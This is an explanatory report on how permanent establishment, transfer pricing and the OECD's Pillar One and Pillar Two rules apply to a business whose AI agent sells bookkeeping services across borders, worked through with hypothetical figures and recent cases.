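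Whether a server creates a PE depends largely on who operates it. When a company buys hosting, the server is normally at the host's disposal, even if the contract reserves a set amount of disk space. The 4 million that Company R pays for servers therefore gives it no PE in Country S. If it owned or leased the machines and ran them itself, it could have one, depending on what the machines do. Displaying advertisements or keeping a spare copy of a website is auxiliary, but concluding the contract, taking the payment and delivering the product through the server is the seller's main business.

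Unstaffed equipment can thus create a taxable presence more easily under the income tax rule than under the EU's VAT rule, under which the gaming machines in *Berkholz* did not qualify because they lacked staff. In 1996 Germany's Federal Fiscal Court held that a Dutch company's underground oil pipeline was a PE, although the company controlled it by computer from the Netherlands and had no staff in Germany.

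Britain gives more weight to whether people are involved. Under the British tax authority's manual (HMRC, *INTM266090*), automated machinery may be a PE if personnel are required to set up, operate, control or maintain it. A company that installs a vending machine and leases it to someone else has no PE, but a company that also operates and maintains the machine for its own account could have one. Britain has also stated in the Commentary that, in its view, a server alone can't be an online retailer's PE. The same server could therefore create a PE in one country but not in another.

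Suppose Company R moves its agent onto its own servers in Country M, perhaps because a new law requires it to keep customers' data there. The agent would then find customers, make contracts and do the bookkeeping on those servers, and under the OECD's guidance Company R would probably have a PE in Country M. If it rented the same capacity from a cloud provider in the same city, it would have none. If it bought its own servers in Country S instead, Country S would gain a claim to income tax even though the company had no customers there. The server rule is workable, but it depends on the location of hardware, which a company can put almost anywhere.

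### Software that makes contracts

A foreign company can have a PE without premises if a person acting for it in the country habitually concludes its contracts, or habitually plays the principal role leading to contracts that the company routinely approves without material changes. The OECD (2017) update introduced the wording about the principal role. Older treaties generally require authority to conclude contracts in the company's name, and many still apply because countries such as Britain and Ireland chose not to adopt the new wording across their existing treaties.

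Company R's agent does nearly everything on this list. It closes thousands of deals a year, and the contracts are for Company R's own services. A human representative who did the same in Country M would give Company R a PE, but the agent doesn't because it is not a "person" and probably doesn't act "in" Country M.

The model's definition of a person includes an individual, a company and any other body of persons. The best argument for counting software as a person is that the word "includes" leaves the list open and the Commentary gives the term a very wide sense. But everything on the list can have rights and debts, and software can't. The closest comparison is a website, which under the Commentary is not a person and so can't be a dependent agent. The Commentary bases this on the website's legal status. Country M could reply that an agent in 2026 negotiates, while a website in 2000 displayed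 an order form, but the ability to negotiate doesn't change software's legal status.

National law could change that. The model treaty's definition of a company covers any entity treated as a body corporate for tax purposes, so a country that made AI systems corporate taxpayers might also make them persons under its treaties. *The International Taxation of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence (AAI)* (de Lima Carvalho, 2019) discusses how countries might tax income attributable to autonomous AI.

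Even if Country M won the argument about "person", it would still have to show that the agent acts in Country M. A salesman who telephones customers from Country R doesn't act there, however many contracts he closes. The agent's position is much the same, since it runs on servers in Country S under supervisors in Country R. Country M's case would be stronger if the agent ran on customers' own laptops, because some of the negotiating would physically happen in Country M. For an agent in the cloud, the word "in" is probably a bigger obstacle than "person", though the debate about AI and PEs more naturally starts with "person".

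The exception for independent agents covers the other businesses that help with a sale. A marketplace in Country M that sells bookkeeping on commission for Company R and forty competitors is acting in the ordinary course of its own business and does not give Company R a PE. A subsidiary that works only for Company R can't rely on this exception under the 2017 wording. If a customer in Country M uses its own AI agent to choose a bookkeeper, that agent acts for the customer, so it can't be Company R's dependent agent, wherever it runs.

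### Does Article 5 fail?

Lucas Gribinski argues in the 18 May 2026 issue of Tax Notes International that the test for a taxable presence falls short for autonomous AI. De Lima Carvalho has an article in the same issue on agentic AI as a permanent establishment. A week later, Gribinski argued in the same journal that existing reforms fall short too. *No Need to Reboot* (Tax Notes Federal, 2026) takes the view that generative AI fits the existing rules of American tax law.

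Article 5 gives a clear answer for Company R, which has no PE in Country M. Anyone who considers that answer unfair has to argue that Country M ought to tax some of the profit, for instance because its customers, courts and payment systems made the sales possible. That argument is respectable, but it applied equally when Company R's clerks sold by telephone. Article 5 recognises places and persons, so a court would have to classify the agent's software as one or the other before it could treat the agent itself as a PE.

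Nyamongo, in *Rethinking the Nexus Rules in the Age of Artificial Intelligence-Driven Business Models*, asks whether the law should understand AI as a tool, an agent or a form of capital. The choice affects which part of Article 5 applies, but none of the three answers gives Country M a PE. If Company R's AI agent is a tool, Company R is doing business from Country R. If it is an agent in the legal sense, Country M has to show that it is a "person" acting "in" Country M. If it is capital, like a pipeline, the inspector has to look for the equipment, which is in Country S and belongs to the host.

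Nyamongo thinks autonomous AI breaks the link between income and human activity that the PE concept relies on, and distinguishes AI that acts without human review from AI that helps a person do a job. This distinction could matter a great deal for residence, or for working out who earned the profit, but it matters less for whether there is a PE. If a manager in Country R approved all the agent's contracts, Country M would still have no PE to tax.

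### How far courts stretch presence

Courts have been willing to look beyond formal arrangements when a foreign company seems to be doing business in their country. One example is a Spanish case about the computer maker Dell, which people often cite for the idea of a "virtual PE". An Irish Dell company sold computers in Spain with the help of a Spanish subsidiary. According to International Tax Review's *Spanish Supreme Court anticipates the effects of the BEPS Project*, the work in Spain included soliciting customers, processing orders, storage, installation and credit checks on customers. The Irish company denied having a fixed place of business because the subsidiary did all this work. The tax authorities argued that it had both a fixed place and a dependent agent, and in 2016 the Supreme Court upheld the finding of a PE.

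The "virtual" part comes from an earlier stage of the dispute, in 2012, when an administrative tribunal also treated Dell's online shop as a PE, although the server was outside Spain. That reasoning would help Country M, but it goes against the OECD's guidance on websites. The case also didn't depend on it, because Dell's subsidiary had people and premises in Spain. Norway's Supreme Court found no PE in a similar Dell arrangement in 2011, because the Norwegian subsidiary couldn't legally bind the Irish company.

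France's highest administrative court took the broader view in 2020. Staff of a French company arranged contracts for Valueclick, an online advertising business in Ireland, and the Irish company signed them. International Tax Review's *Conseil d'Etat recharacterises the existence of a PE in the digital economy* reports that the lower court had found no dependent agent, although the signature appeared to be "purely formal". The higher court looked at what happened in practice and found that there was a dependent agent. If Company R put two salespeople in Country M and had software in Country R approve whatever they agreed, a court that followed this approach would probably find a PE.

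India's Supreme Court went further on premises in *Hyatt* (2025). A Hyatt company in Dubai had a 20-year agreement to oversee another company's hotels in India. It argued that it only gave strategic advice from abroad and had no office in the hotels. The court found that it controlled staffing, pricing, finances and daily operations, that its employees visited regularly, and that its fees depended on the hotels' results. The court held that the hotels were at Hyatt's disposal and that its operational control created a fixed place PE (Tax Notes International, 2025), even though Hyatt had no exclusive right to any part of the hotels and no single employee stayed for long.

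Country M's most promising argument is based on *Hyatt*. If Company R's agent ran a customer's entire finance department, setting budgets, paying suppliers and directing staff, Country M could argue that Company R controls part of the customer's business from inside the customer's premises. But Hyatt's own people went to the hotels, where its business took place. Nobody from Company R visits the customer, and an agent that only keeps the books has much less control. To rule for Country M, a court would have to accept that remote control is enough without any physical presence, which the court in *Hyatt* didn't decide.

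Indian tribunals have also refused to count services performed from abroad. Many treaties with developing countries follow the United Nations' model, under which a company also has a PE if its employees or other personnel provide services in the country for more than 183 days in a year. In a 2024 case about the law firm Clifford Chance, a Delhi tribunal held that lawyers who advised Indian clients from Singapore did not count towards a similar limit. It would be even harder to argue that software counts as "personnel".

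Businesses also find it hard to predict when Indian courts will decide that a foreign company has a PE. In October 2025 NITI Aayog, the Indian government's think tank, complained that tax authorities and tribunals had ruled inconsistently on this question, according to EY (2025).

All these companies had people in the country, and the courts disagreed mainly about whose people and premises they were. An AI agent lets a company sell there without sending anyone, so the company avoids the facts that such cases depend on.

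### Counting sales instead of offices

Some countries have a significant economic presence (SEP) rule, which makes a foreign company taxable once its sales or users in the country pass a threshold, even if it has no office there. Homa (2024), in *The Future of the Digital Permanent Establishment Concept*, considers a similar idea, the digital permanent establishment (PE), as a response to businesses that earn large revenues without a physical presence. The European Commission proposed a digital PE for the whole EU in 2018, but the member states never adopted it.

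| Rule | Sales in the country | Other signs of presence | What a company must meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, since 2022 | More than 20 million rupees a year (about $220,000) | 300,000 users | Either test |
| Colombia, since 2024 | 31,300 tax units a year (about $400,000) | 300,000 users, or prices or payment in pesos | The sales test and one other sign |
| EU proposal, 2018 | More than €7 million a year from digital services | 100,000 users, or 3,000 business contracts | Any one test |

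Company R's sales of 40 million in Country M would meet any of these sales tests if its figures were in dollars. Colombia's rule would also require it to quote prices or accept payment in the local currency, as a seller to small businesses and consumers normally would.

Nyamongo considers SEP conceptually ill suited to AI and says the main reform proposals deal more with moving profit between countries than with nexus. The criticism of SEP seems too harsh as far as nexus goes. An SEP test works for Company R because it doesn't depend on who or what made the sale. Its weakness is that it establishes a right to tax without showing how much profit the country should get, a problem that is separate from nexus even for an ordinary PE.

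Thresholds also give companies a reason to split up. Company R could divide its business among 200 companies that each sold 200,000 a year, and all of them would fall below India's sales threshold. Staffing 200 companies with people would be extremely expensive, but copies of an agent could run them all. Country M would need a rule that adds up the sales of related companies, though this wouldn't help with 200 unrelated small sellers.

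Treaties are a more immediate obstacle, because an SEP rule is national law and a treaty's PE requirement normally overrides it. India lets a taxpayer from a treaty country use either the treaty or Indian law, whichever is more favourable, so a company with large Indian sales and no PE chooses the treaty. The EU's proposal had the same limit for non-EU companies whose home country had a treaty with the member state concerned. SEP rules therefore apply mainly to companies from countries without a treaty.

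Country M could ask Country R to add an SEP test to their treaty, but Country R has little reason to agree. If Country M taxed the whole profit, Country R would normally have to credit that tax against the 2 million it would otherwise collect, leaving it with nothing. Even if Country M could tax only half the profit, Country R would lose 1 million.

A new Commentary would be easier to agree on than a new treaty, but it might not be enough. EY (2025) pointed out after the 2025 update that some countries use later Commentary to interpret older treaties, while others keep to the guidance in force when they signed. If the OECD revised the Commentary to say that an AI agent can be a person, the effect on existing treaties would therefore vary by country.

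Harpaz (2025), in *Global Tax Wars in the Digital Era*, argues that the United Nations convention on tax cooperation, now being prepared with overwhelming support from the Global South, should revisit the PE standard and move towards taxing economic presence. This would directly address the treaty problem if enough countries joined. But many of the rich countries that have led the OECD's work would lose revenue, and Harpaz recognises that the convention would have to reconcile their interests with those of the countries that would gain. Some developing countries also have a narrower option in Article 12B of the UN model, which allows tax on payments for automated digital services without a PE.

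The treaty between Countries R and M contains neither an SEP test nor Article 12B. Company R has no PE in Country M and owes no income tax there, although all its customers are in that country. It pays 2 million in tax in Country R, which is 10% of its profit.

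## Dividing profit between countries when software does the work

Suppose Countries M and R add a sales test to their treaty, making Company R taxable in Country M. Country M may still collect almost nothing because, as Hebous and colleagues point out, the traditional rules may allocate little or no profit to a place without staff, assets or risks.

Transfer-pricing rules divide profit between related companies, and treaties apply much the same method to a company and its own permanent establishment (PE). An inspector who applies these rules looks for the people who make the important decisions, but at Company R software makes most of the daily ones.

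### How a transfer-pricing analysis works

The method is easiest to follow with two companies. Say Company R sets up a subsidiary in Country M, whose few employees advertise the service and deal with complaints at a cost of 1 million a year. The subsidiary buys the bookkeeping from Company R and sells it to customers for 40 million. The guidelines in OECD (2022), which many countries follow, lead an inspector to an arm's-length price between the two companies in roughly five steps:

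1. List what each company does, what it owns or uses, and which risks it runs. The subsidiary advertises and answers complaints. Company R runs the agent, owns the software it has built around the model, and loses money if customers leave or the agent makes expensive mistakes.
2. Find out who controls those risks. A contract might make the subsidiary pay for the agent's mistakes, but the inspector accepts this only if people at the subsidiary really decide whether to take the risk and how to handle it, and if the subsidiary could afford the loss.
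3. Choose a method. The OECD has five, which compare prices, compare profit margins in one of three ways, or split the combined profit. Here the inspector would probably test the subsidiary's profit margin, because its work is simple and other firms do similar work.
4. Find comparables, meaning independent firms that do similar work in similar markets. Say they typically earn 3% of sales.
5. Calculate the profit. The subsidiary should earn 3% of 40 million, or 1.2 million. After its own costs of 1 million, it can pay Company R 37.8 million.

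Company R keeps whatever profit is left. The largest sums are usually in this remainder, and the rules assign it to the company whose people control the important risks and assets.

### When the agent sets prices and manages risk

An AI agent complicates the first step, in which the inspector lists a company's functions and assets. The inspector counts selling as a function when the company's people do it, but counts software as an asset. If an agent replaces a salesperson, the inspector lists an asset in place of a function and has to ask who is in charge of the software.

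Company R's agent quotes a price for every job, and the company loses money if the quotes are too low. Nobody at Company R sees most of the quotes. But the guidelines allow a company to hand the daily management of a risk to an outsider and still control that risk, as long as its own people set the objectives, choose the outsider and judge the results. This rule fits an agent quite well, so the managers in Country R who set a minimum price and can switch the agent off control the pricing risk.

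Dividing the profit is harder when people barely supervise the agent. For example, an agent might decide how much credit to give customers, while a manager approves its credit policy every month without reading it. Under the guidelines, a person who only signs off on others' decisions doesn't control the risk. When people in another office made those decisions, the profit went to that office, but here the agent makes them, so there is no such office. A tax inspector would probably look for the company with the most control, so even a little real supervision could be enough for a company to be allocated all the profit from the risk.

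The subsidiary's agent might also bargain with Company R's agent over the 37.8 million. The result would be very weak evidence of a market price, because one group chose both agents' goals. American and OECD guidance doesn't directly address dealings between AI systems, according to Shaw, in *Proactive AI governance needed for international tax challenges, experts say*, a report on a panel of advisers from the accounting firm Grant Thornton. That makes it important for companies to record who controls the systems' decisions.

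### When the agent improves the product

Much of Company R's profit comes from its software, which is an intangible asset. Multinational groups have often put patents and brands in a tax-haven company that had the legal title but no staff. To counter this, the OECD tells inspectors to look at who performs and controls the development, enhancement, maintenance, protection and exploitation of the asset (DEMPE). A company that only holds the title has no claim to the profit, and one that only puts up the money gets no more than a return on that money.

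Suppose engineers in Country R wrote the first version of the software, and the agent has rewritten its own instructions whenever a customer corrected an entry. After two years, the agent has done most of the enhancement. The developer in Country D supplied the model that made this possible, but it is an independent company and has received its fee. The customers in Country M supplied the corrections, but they aren't part of the business, so under the rules Country M gets no share of the profit for them. The profit stays in Country R because the engineers there decide what the agent may change and test the results, even though they now do little of the work.

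Country M does better if a group company there collects the corrections, because the group then has to pay that company for them. Pastore, Osborn and Giardelli (2026) discuss a subsidiary that supplies user data to its parent. If the parent downloads the data, the subsidiary may have transferred an asset. If the parent instead uses the data on the subsidiary's systems, the subsidiary may have provided a service, which is priced under different rules. An article on Mondaq adds that the value of such data is uncertain, which makes the price easier for tax authorities to challenge.

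Large groups may have several companies that supply data, retrain the model, write its instructions or monitor it. The group has to separate routine maintenance from work that creates value, because a lot of tax can depend on the difference. Suppose a team in Country M corrects the agent's output and costs 2 million a year. If its work is a routine service priced at cost plus 8%, the team earns a taxable profit of 160,000. If Country M can show that the team is responsible for a quarter of a product that earns 20 million, it can claim 5 million. Mat Knudson, another member of the panel, said the larger disputes often concern this kind of claim rather than the mark-up.

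Australia's tax office has published guidance, Practical Compliance Guideline 2024/1, on transfers of intangibles to related companies abroad and arrangements with a similar effect, such as a group ignoring the work its Australian staff do on software owned by a foreign company. The guideline sets out the evidence the tax office may ask for. Geale and Varrasso have no doubt that AI systems are valuable intangibles, but they point out that these requirements assume people make the decisions and do the work. If an agent gradually took over an Australian team's job, there might be no contract or board minute to show when the work of improving the software left Australia. The agent's log of its own changes might show this, if the company had kept one.

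### The profit of a PE

In the original case, Company R has no subsidiary in Country M, only a PE that the revised treaty deems to exist. A company can't make a contract with itself, so the inspector has no contract to start from. Under the OECD's *2010 Report on the Attribution of Profits to Permanent Establishments*, the inspector treats the PE as a separate company. The inspector assigns it the risks and assets for which people there perform the "significant people functions", then prices its dealings with the rest of Company R. For example, a bank's loan normally belongs to the branch whose staff decided to make it.

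The OECD didn't define these functions in general terms. HMRC's *International Manual* explains that they depend on the business and typically require active decision-making. When the report came out, Correa expected uncertainty about what counts as one to continue. The OECD published more guidance in 2018, but a former official who worked on it told International Tax Review that the project had shown how differently countries interpret the rules.

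This uncertainty doesn't help Country M. Nobody works there for Company R, so the PE has no significant people functions and is attributed no risks, assets or profit. Even if Country M persuaded a court that an agent's decisions count as such functions, the agent makes them on servers in Country S.

### Where else the profit could go

The current rules favour the people who set the agent's limits, but there are arguments for three other places.

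| Candidate | Why profit might belong there | What it gets now | How easily it moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who set the agent's limits (Country R) | They decide which risks the business takes | The remaining profit of 20 million | Quite easily, if there are only a few of them |
| Legal owner of the model (Country D) | The product depends on the model | A fee of 12 million | A contract can move the title, but moving the researchers is harder |
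| Servers (Country S) | The agent runs there | Rent of 4 million | The software can move overnight, but the building can't |
| Customers (Country M) | They use the service and pay for it | No profit | Hardly at all |

Hosting the servers that run AI services gives a country only a limited claim to the profit. In Tax Notes Federal, advisers at the accounting firm KPMG consider a group that runs its AI services from a data centre owned by a local subsidiary. A large centre creates only a few dozen permanent jobs, mostly in maintenance and technical work. Managers elsewhere usually decide whether to build it and how much capacity it needs, so they control the main risks. The local subsidiary therefore earns a routine mark-up on its costs.

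Centres built for AI earn more profit only because their costs are higher. A mark-up of 8% gives a profit of 8 million on costs of 100 million, and 24 million on costs of 300 million. The KPMG advisers wouldn't normally give the local company extra profit for cheap electricity or a cold climate, because the landowner may already charge for these advantages and the group can usually build elsewhere. If the centre were also a permanent establishment of the group's main company, they think any further profit would often be minimal or zero.

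KPMG's advisers apply the rules correctly here, although the firm works for multinational companies. A tax authority could more reasonably object to the rules themselves, which allocate most of the profit to the place where a few managers approve the investment.

The KPMG advisers also argue that the country where a business customer uses an agent already gets its share of the tax. If Company R's service saves a shop in Country M 1,000, the shop's profit rises by 1,000 and it pays 250 more in tax. This is fair for business customers, at least until competition makes them pass the saving on. But a quarter of Company R's sales are to consumers, who owe no tax on what they save.

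### Four answers for Country M

Country M could claim anywhere from none to all of Company R's profit. The table assumes Country R gives up its 10% tax on whatever profit Country M taxes.

| Method | Profit in M (millions) | Tax in M | Tax in R | Total tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No people in M, so no profit | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Routine return of 3% of sales | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.88 | 2.18 |
| Formula: half sales, half payroll and assets | 10 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 3.5 |
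| All the profit | 20 | 5.0 | 0 | 5.0 |

The first row shows the result of the OECD's method, which makes the new treaty right worthless to Country M no matter how much Company R sells there.

The 3% return treats Country M as if an ordinary distributor worked there. This is a fiction, but it would be cheap to administer. Governments already use a similar scheme for real distributors, the OECD's Amount B, which sets standard returns for routine marketing and distribution of goods. In January 2026 an official of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority, said that the agency might extend its draft rules on Amount B to some digital transactions (Bloomberg Law, *US Mulls Expanding Reach of Simplified Transfer Pricing Rules*, 2026). Even the extended rules would probably apply only if somebody in Country M did the distributing.

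The formula allocates half of the profit by sales, which are all in Country M. It allocates the other half by payroll and assets, which are all in Country R if the formula ignores rented servers. Country M gets 10 million of the profit without anyone having to decide who controls the agent.

Taxing all the profit where the customers are amounts to dividing it by a formula based only on sales. This is hard to defend because it gives nothing to the country where people built the service and still supervise it.

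### How model fees move profit

All four answers start from a profit of 20 million, which is what remains of 32 million after Company R deducts the 12 million it pays for the model. The fee is the developer's income, so Country D can tax any profit the developer makes on it. If human bookkeepers in Country R did the same work, Country R would tax their wages instead.

Company R and the developer are independent, so a tax authority has little reason to doubt the price. But if one group owned both, it could set whatever price suited it. If Country D taxed profit at 5% and the group raised the fee from 12 million to 22 million, Company R's profit would fall to 10 million. Country R would lose 1 million in tax, and Country D would gain 0.5 million. If Country M instead taxed all of Company R's profit, Country M would lose 2.5 million in tax, and the group would save 2 million overall.

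The authority's simplest response is to find out what the developer charges other customers. Developers often publish a price for each unit of text that a model processes, so model fees can be easier to check than royalties for a brand. If outsiders would pay 13 million for the same use, the authority can disallow the other 9 million. The group may reply that Company R gets a faster or specially trained model. The comparison weakens as the differences grow, and the authority can't make it at all if the developer sells the model to nobody else.

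The authority can also dispute what the fee is for. When companies in a group share an AI agent, it is unclear whether they are dealing in services or intellectual property, according to Mayer Brown's *Companies Sharing of AI Agents Risks More Tax Fights* (2026). Anthony Pastore, a partner at the firm, thinks existing American rules on cloud computing and digital content may help until there is guidance on AI. Shaw explains that those rules generally treat access over a network as a service, whereas payment for a right to exploit a model may be a royalty. The KPMG advisers see a similar problem under treaties when a developer gives a cloud company a copy of its model. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, might count as secret know-how, even though the cloud company can't learn anything by looking at them. How the payment is classified can also determine whether the payer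 must withhold tax.

Whether a group transfers its model as an intangible or provides access to it as a service also affects whether the tax authority can use hindsight. Under an American rule, the price of an intangible must be commensurate with the income it produces, so the IRS can adjust the price later if profits turn out higher than the company forecast. An IRS memo of January 2025 strengthened this power, and tax advisers objected that it went too far (Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Official Defends Periodic Adjustment Transfer Pricing Memo* (2025)). But the rule covers only intangibles, not services (Bloomberg Government's *IRS Revives Commensurate-With-Income Standard in Transfer Pricing*), so a group has a reason to provide access to its model as a service rather than transfer the model. Under the OECD's similar approach to hard-to-value intangibles, tax authorities can use later results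 as evidence that the original price was wrong.

Sometimes the dispute is about whether the companies are related. A developer might invest 50 million in Company R, which then spends the money on the developer's model. Bloomberg Government's *Circular AI Deals Threaten to Trip Transfer Pricing Rules* (2026) reports that such deals could lead tax authorities to ask whether the investor and customer count as related. If they are related, the authority can check the fee against the price independent companies would agree on.

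Such challenges can take decades. In 2025 an American appeals court sent a dispute between the IRS and Medtronic, a medical device maker, back to the lower court for the second time. It concerned licence fees from 2005 and 2006. Some countries avoid arguing about the price by limiting how much of a payment a company may deduct, although Hebous and colleagues consider such rules imperfect even where they work best.

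### What American officials said in 2026

In 2026, American officials said more about using AI for transfer pricing analysis than about dividing an agent's profit. In July the IRS's director of treaty and transfer pricing operations said that AI can "support your legal, economic, and factual judgment" but shouldn't replace it. According to EY's *Report on recent US international tax developments* (2026), she also expected expert witnesses to explain any AI tools they had used, and said the IRS would want to test their formulas. An economist who used AI to find the comparables in step 4 would therefore have to show how the AI chose them.

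Rebecca Burch, the senior American delegate to the OECD, said in June that the organisation's talks on taxing the digital economy should not cover AI, because the problem would become too hard to define and the talks would never move forward (Bloomberg Law, *AI Has No Place in Global Digital Tax Talks, US Official Says*, 2026). If other countries agree, tax inspectors will have to keep applying the existing rules to AI agents.

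### Arm's length or a formula?

The KPMG advisers would keep the arm's-length principle. They argue that an agent's profit depends on the people who developed it and the businesses that use it, and that the countries where those people and businesses are based paid for the infrastructure, education and courts they relied on. Those countries would have less reason to keep funding these things if the tax went elsewhere. The advisers also doubt that anyone could design a workable permanent establishment rule for AI agents. A government would have to define an agent, decide where it is, and choose which of the businesses behind it to tax. A developer that charges a flat fee has no income that an inspector could trace to a particular sale.

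These are good reasons not to treat the agent itself as a PE, but they are weaker against a formula, which doesn't require anyone to locate the agent or decide what counts as an agent.

AI also strengthens the case for a formula, because so few people may control the profit. If ten people in Country R set the agent's limits and they all move to a country with no corporate tax, the right to most of the 20 million could move with them, even though the customers and the product stay the same. Country R might tax the value of the software as it left, but only once. A company with hundreds of clerks would find such a move much harder. Intellectual property already moves for tax reasons. Harshberger (2026) reported in *Moving IP to US Encounters a Problem* that companies were keen to bring theirs back to the United States after changes to the global minimum tax.

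A formula applied to a whole group's profit would also remove the incentive to inflate model fees. If one group owned both Company R and the developer, and the developer spent 2 million providing the model, the group's profit would be 30 million whether the fee was 12 million or 22 million.

Companies can still manipulate a formula. The half-and-half formula allocates 10 million of profit according to a payroll of only 4 million, so moving 1 million of wages to another country moves 2.5 million of profit. The split also depends on which assets the formula counts. If it counted the rented servers at their annual cost of 4 million, Countries R and S would get 5 million each, although Company R has no staff or customers in Country S. Using sales alone would avoid both problems, but Country R would get none of the profit.

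Formulas work inside countries. American states use them to divide companies' profits, and Canadian provinces generally give equal weight to revenue and payroll. Agreement between countries is much harder. The European Commission proposed a common formula in 2011 and 2016, but the member states never adopted it. Without agreement, each country would prefer the formula that suited it best. If Country M counted only sales and Country R counted only payroll, both would tax the full 20 million, and Company R would owe 7 million in tax.

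Company R doesn't need a formula now, since it is clear who runs the agent and where they work. The arm's-length principle becomes much less convincing when a handful of people control a large profit and could do so from anywhere. Once Country M had a PE to tax, it might not need a new treaty to use a formula, because some treaties still contain an old clause that lets a country divide a company's total profit by formula if this has been its customary practice and the result is consistent with the arm's-length principle.

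## Applying the OECD's two-pillar rules

Governments have drafted a formula for dividing profit between countries, but only for the world's largest companies. It is part of a two-pillar plan that more than 135 countries had agreed on by 2021 (Bajpai, 2026, *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained*). Under Amount A, the main part of Pillar One, countries where these companies sell could tax some of their profit even if the companies had no office there. Pillar Two is the global minimum tax, which tops up a large group's tax to 15% in each country where it operates. Dozens of countries now charge the minimum tax, but Amount A has never taken effect.

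### How Amount A works

The OECD published the text of a treaty, *The Multilateral Convention to Implement Amount A of Pillar One*, in October 2023. It covers groups (a parent company and the companies it controls) with annual revenue above €20 billion and profit before tax above 10% of revenue. Oil, mining and regulated financial businesses are largely exempt.

The treaty treats a profit of 10% of revenue as normal. Market countries may tax a quarter of any profit above that, and they divide this quarter in proportion to the group's sales in each country. Take an invented AI developer with revenue of €30 billion, a profit of €6 billion and 4% of its sales in Country M:

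1. The normal profit is 10% of 30 billion, or 3 billion.
2. The profit above that is 6 billion minus 3 billion, or 3 billion.
3. A quarter of this, 750 million, goes to market countries.
4. Country M's share is 4% of 750 million, or 30 million.
5. Country M taxes it at 25% and collects 7.5 million.

This money is simple to collect because the group files one return for all countries and one company, usually the parent, makes the payments. But the amount is small. If countries split the developer's whole profit in proportion to sales, Country M could tax 240 million, eight times as much.

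Country M could lose even the 30 million if the developer already reported a good profit there. Suppose the developer has a sales company in Country M with few staff, little equipment and a profit of 90 million. The treaty treats 3% of the developer's 1.2 billion of sales there, or 36 million, as normal profit. It then subtracts 90% of the remaining 54 million, or 48.6 million, from Country M's 30 million share, reducing it to zero. The subtraction is only 25% or 35% where a group has more staff and equipment, and it doesn't apply if the local profit is below 50 million. Brazil, Colombia and India objected to parts of this calculation.

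Another country must give up tax on whatever profit Country M gains. According to the OECD's overview of the treaty, this duty falls first on the countries where the group's profit is highest compared with its payroll and depreciation, typically those where it owns intangible assets. A low-tax country where a developer kept its models and had ten employees would fit this description well. A country where the developer owned many data centres would be less likely to have to give up tax, because servers lose value quickly and so add a lot of depreciation.

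### Where a developer's sales count

The 4% figure depends on where the developer's revenue arises, and the treaty has a separate rule for each type of sale. Revenue from online advertising arises where the viewer is. Fees for matching buyers and sellers online are split equally between the buyer's country and the seller's. If Muse sold a Canadian shop's boots to someone in Texas and Meta charged the shop $10 for the sale, $5 would count for Canada and $5 for the United States.

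Revenue from most other services arises in the country where the service is used. This rule is easy to apply when a consumer in Country M subscribes to a chatbot, but it is less clear for the 12 million that Company R pays the developer for its model. Customers in Country M benefit from the model's work, but the developer's customer is Company R, which runs its business from Country R, so the 12 million would probably count as sales in Country R. The developer could have hardly any sales in Country M under Amount A even if its model did the bookkeeping for half the shops there.

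A country can tax its share only if the group's sales there reach €1 million, or €250,000 if the country's GDP is below €40 billion. According to the OECD's factsheets, a group that has no reliable information about where some of its customers are may sometimes divide the revenue from them among countries using statistics such as GDP or consumer spending.

### When a developer makes a loss

Amount A depends on profit, so Country M gets nothing from a developer that loses money, however much it sells there. The effect can last beyond the year of the loss. Suppose the invented developer loses 2 billion in its second year and earns 6 billion again in its third:

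| Invented developer | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 30 billion | 30 billion | 30 billion |
| Profit before tax | 6 billion | −2 billion | 6 billion |
| Profit after subtracting the earlier loss | 6 billion | None | 4 billion |
| Profit for all market countries | 750 million | 0 | 250 million |
| Country M's share | 30 million | 0 | 10 million |
| Country M's tax | 7.5 million | 0 | 2.5 million |

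The developer passes the 10% test in the third year because that test ignores earlier losses. But the calculation of Amount A subtracts them, so Country M collects only a third of what it collected in the first year.

A developer can also fall outside Amount A without making a loss. If it spent an extra 3 billion on training models in the first year and deducted all of it, its profit would fall to exactly 10% of revenue and market countries would get nothing. AI developers have commercial reasons to spend this much, so the spending need not be tax avoidance.

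Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter. Growth rates in the report imply about $33 billion for the first nine months of the year, so Anthropic easily passes the revenue test. But after an operating profit in the second quarter, it had an operating loss of $567 million in the third, which it attributed mainly to expensive short-term computing contracts. A 10% margin that quarter would have required a profit of $1.7 billion. Amount A uses profit before tax for the whole year, so the third-quarter loss isn't conclusive, but Anthropic would probably have owed nothing for 2026 even if the treaty had been in force.

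It might still owe nothing for some time after that. A group that has been outside Amount A for two years must pass two more tests to enter it. Its margin must have been above 10% in at least two of the previous four years, and its total profit over five years, including the current one, must be more than 10% of its total revenue over the same period. If Anthropic's margin first passed 10% in 2027 and stayed there, Amount A could apply to it in 2029 at the earliest.

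Earlier losses could delay this further. Anthropic's net loss for the third quarter was $23.3 billion, mostly because of an accounting charge on convertible notes, a type of debt that can turn into shares. Amount A is based on the profit in a group's accounts, with various adjustments. If those adjustments didn't remove the charge, it could cancel several years of later profit, even though it has nothing to do with what customers paid for Claude.

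How Amount A applies to a conglomerate also depends on its other businesses. A company with a very profitable advertising business could be within Amount A even if its AI division lost money, but the AI losses would reduce the profit available to market countries. If the whole group missed the 10% margin, Amount A could still apply to a division that passed both tests, provided the group reported that division's results separately.

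### How the global minimum tax works

The global minimum tax depends on how much tax a group pays in each country where it earns a profit, not on where its customers are. It applies to groups with revenue of at least €750 million in two of the previous four years, so it covers many more companies than Amount A would.

If a group pays less than 15% in a country, it owes a top-up tax. In the long run, the formula is:

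**Top-up = (15% − tax rate paid) × (profit − 5% of payroll − 5% of tangible assets)**

The deduction for payroll and tangible assets, such as buildings and machines, lets a country offer a low tax rate on a modest return from real activity. Suppose a group's unit in one country earns a profit of 100 million, pays 5% tax, has a payroll of 20 million and owns tangible assets worth 30 million. The deduction is 5% of 50 million, or 2.5 million, and the tax rate is 10 percentage points below the 15% minimum. The top-up tax is therefore 10% of the remaining 97.5 million, or 9.75 million.

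The deduction shrinks to the 5% rates by 2033. In 2026 it is 9.4% of payroll and 7.4% of tangible assets, which would make the top-up 9.59 million.

Now suppose an AI agent replaces most of the staff. Payroll falls from 20 million to 2 million, and the unit pays the other 18 million to an outside developer, so its profit doesn't change. At the long-run rates, the deduction falls to 1.6 million and the group's top-up tax rises by only 90,000, to 9.84 million.

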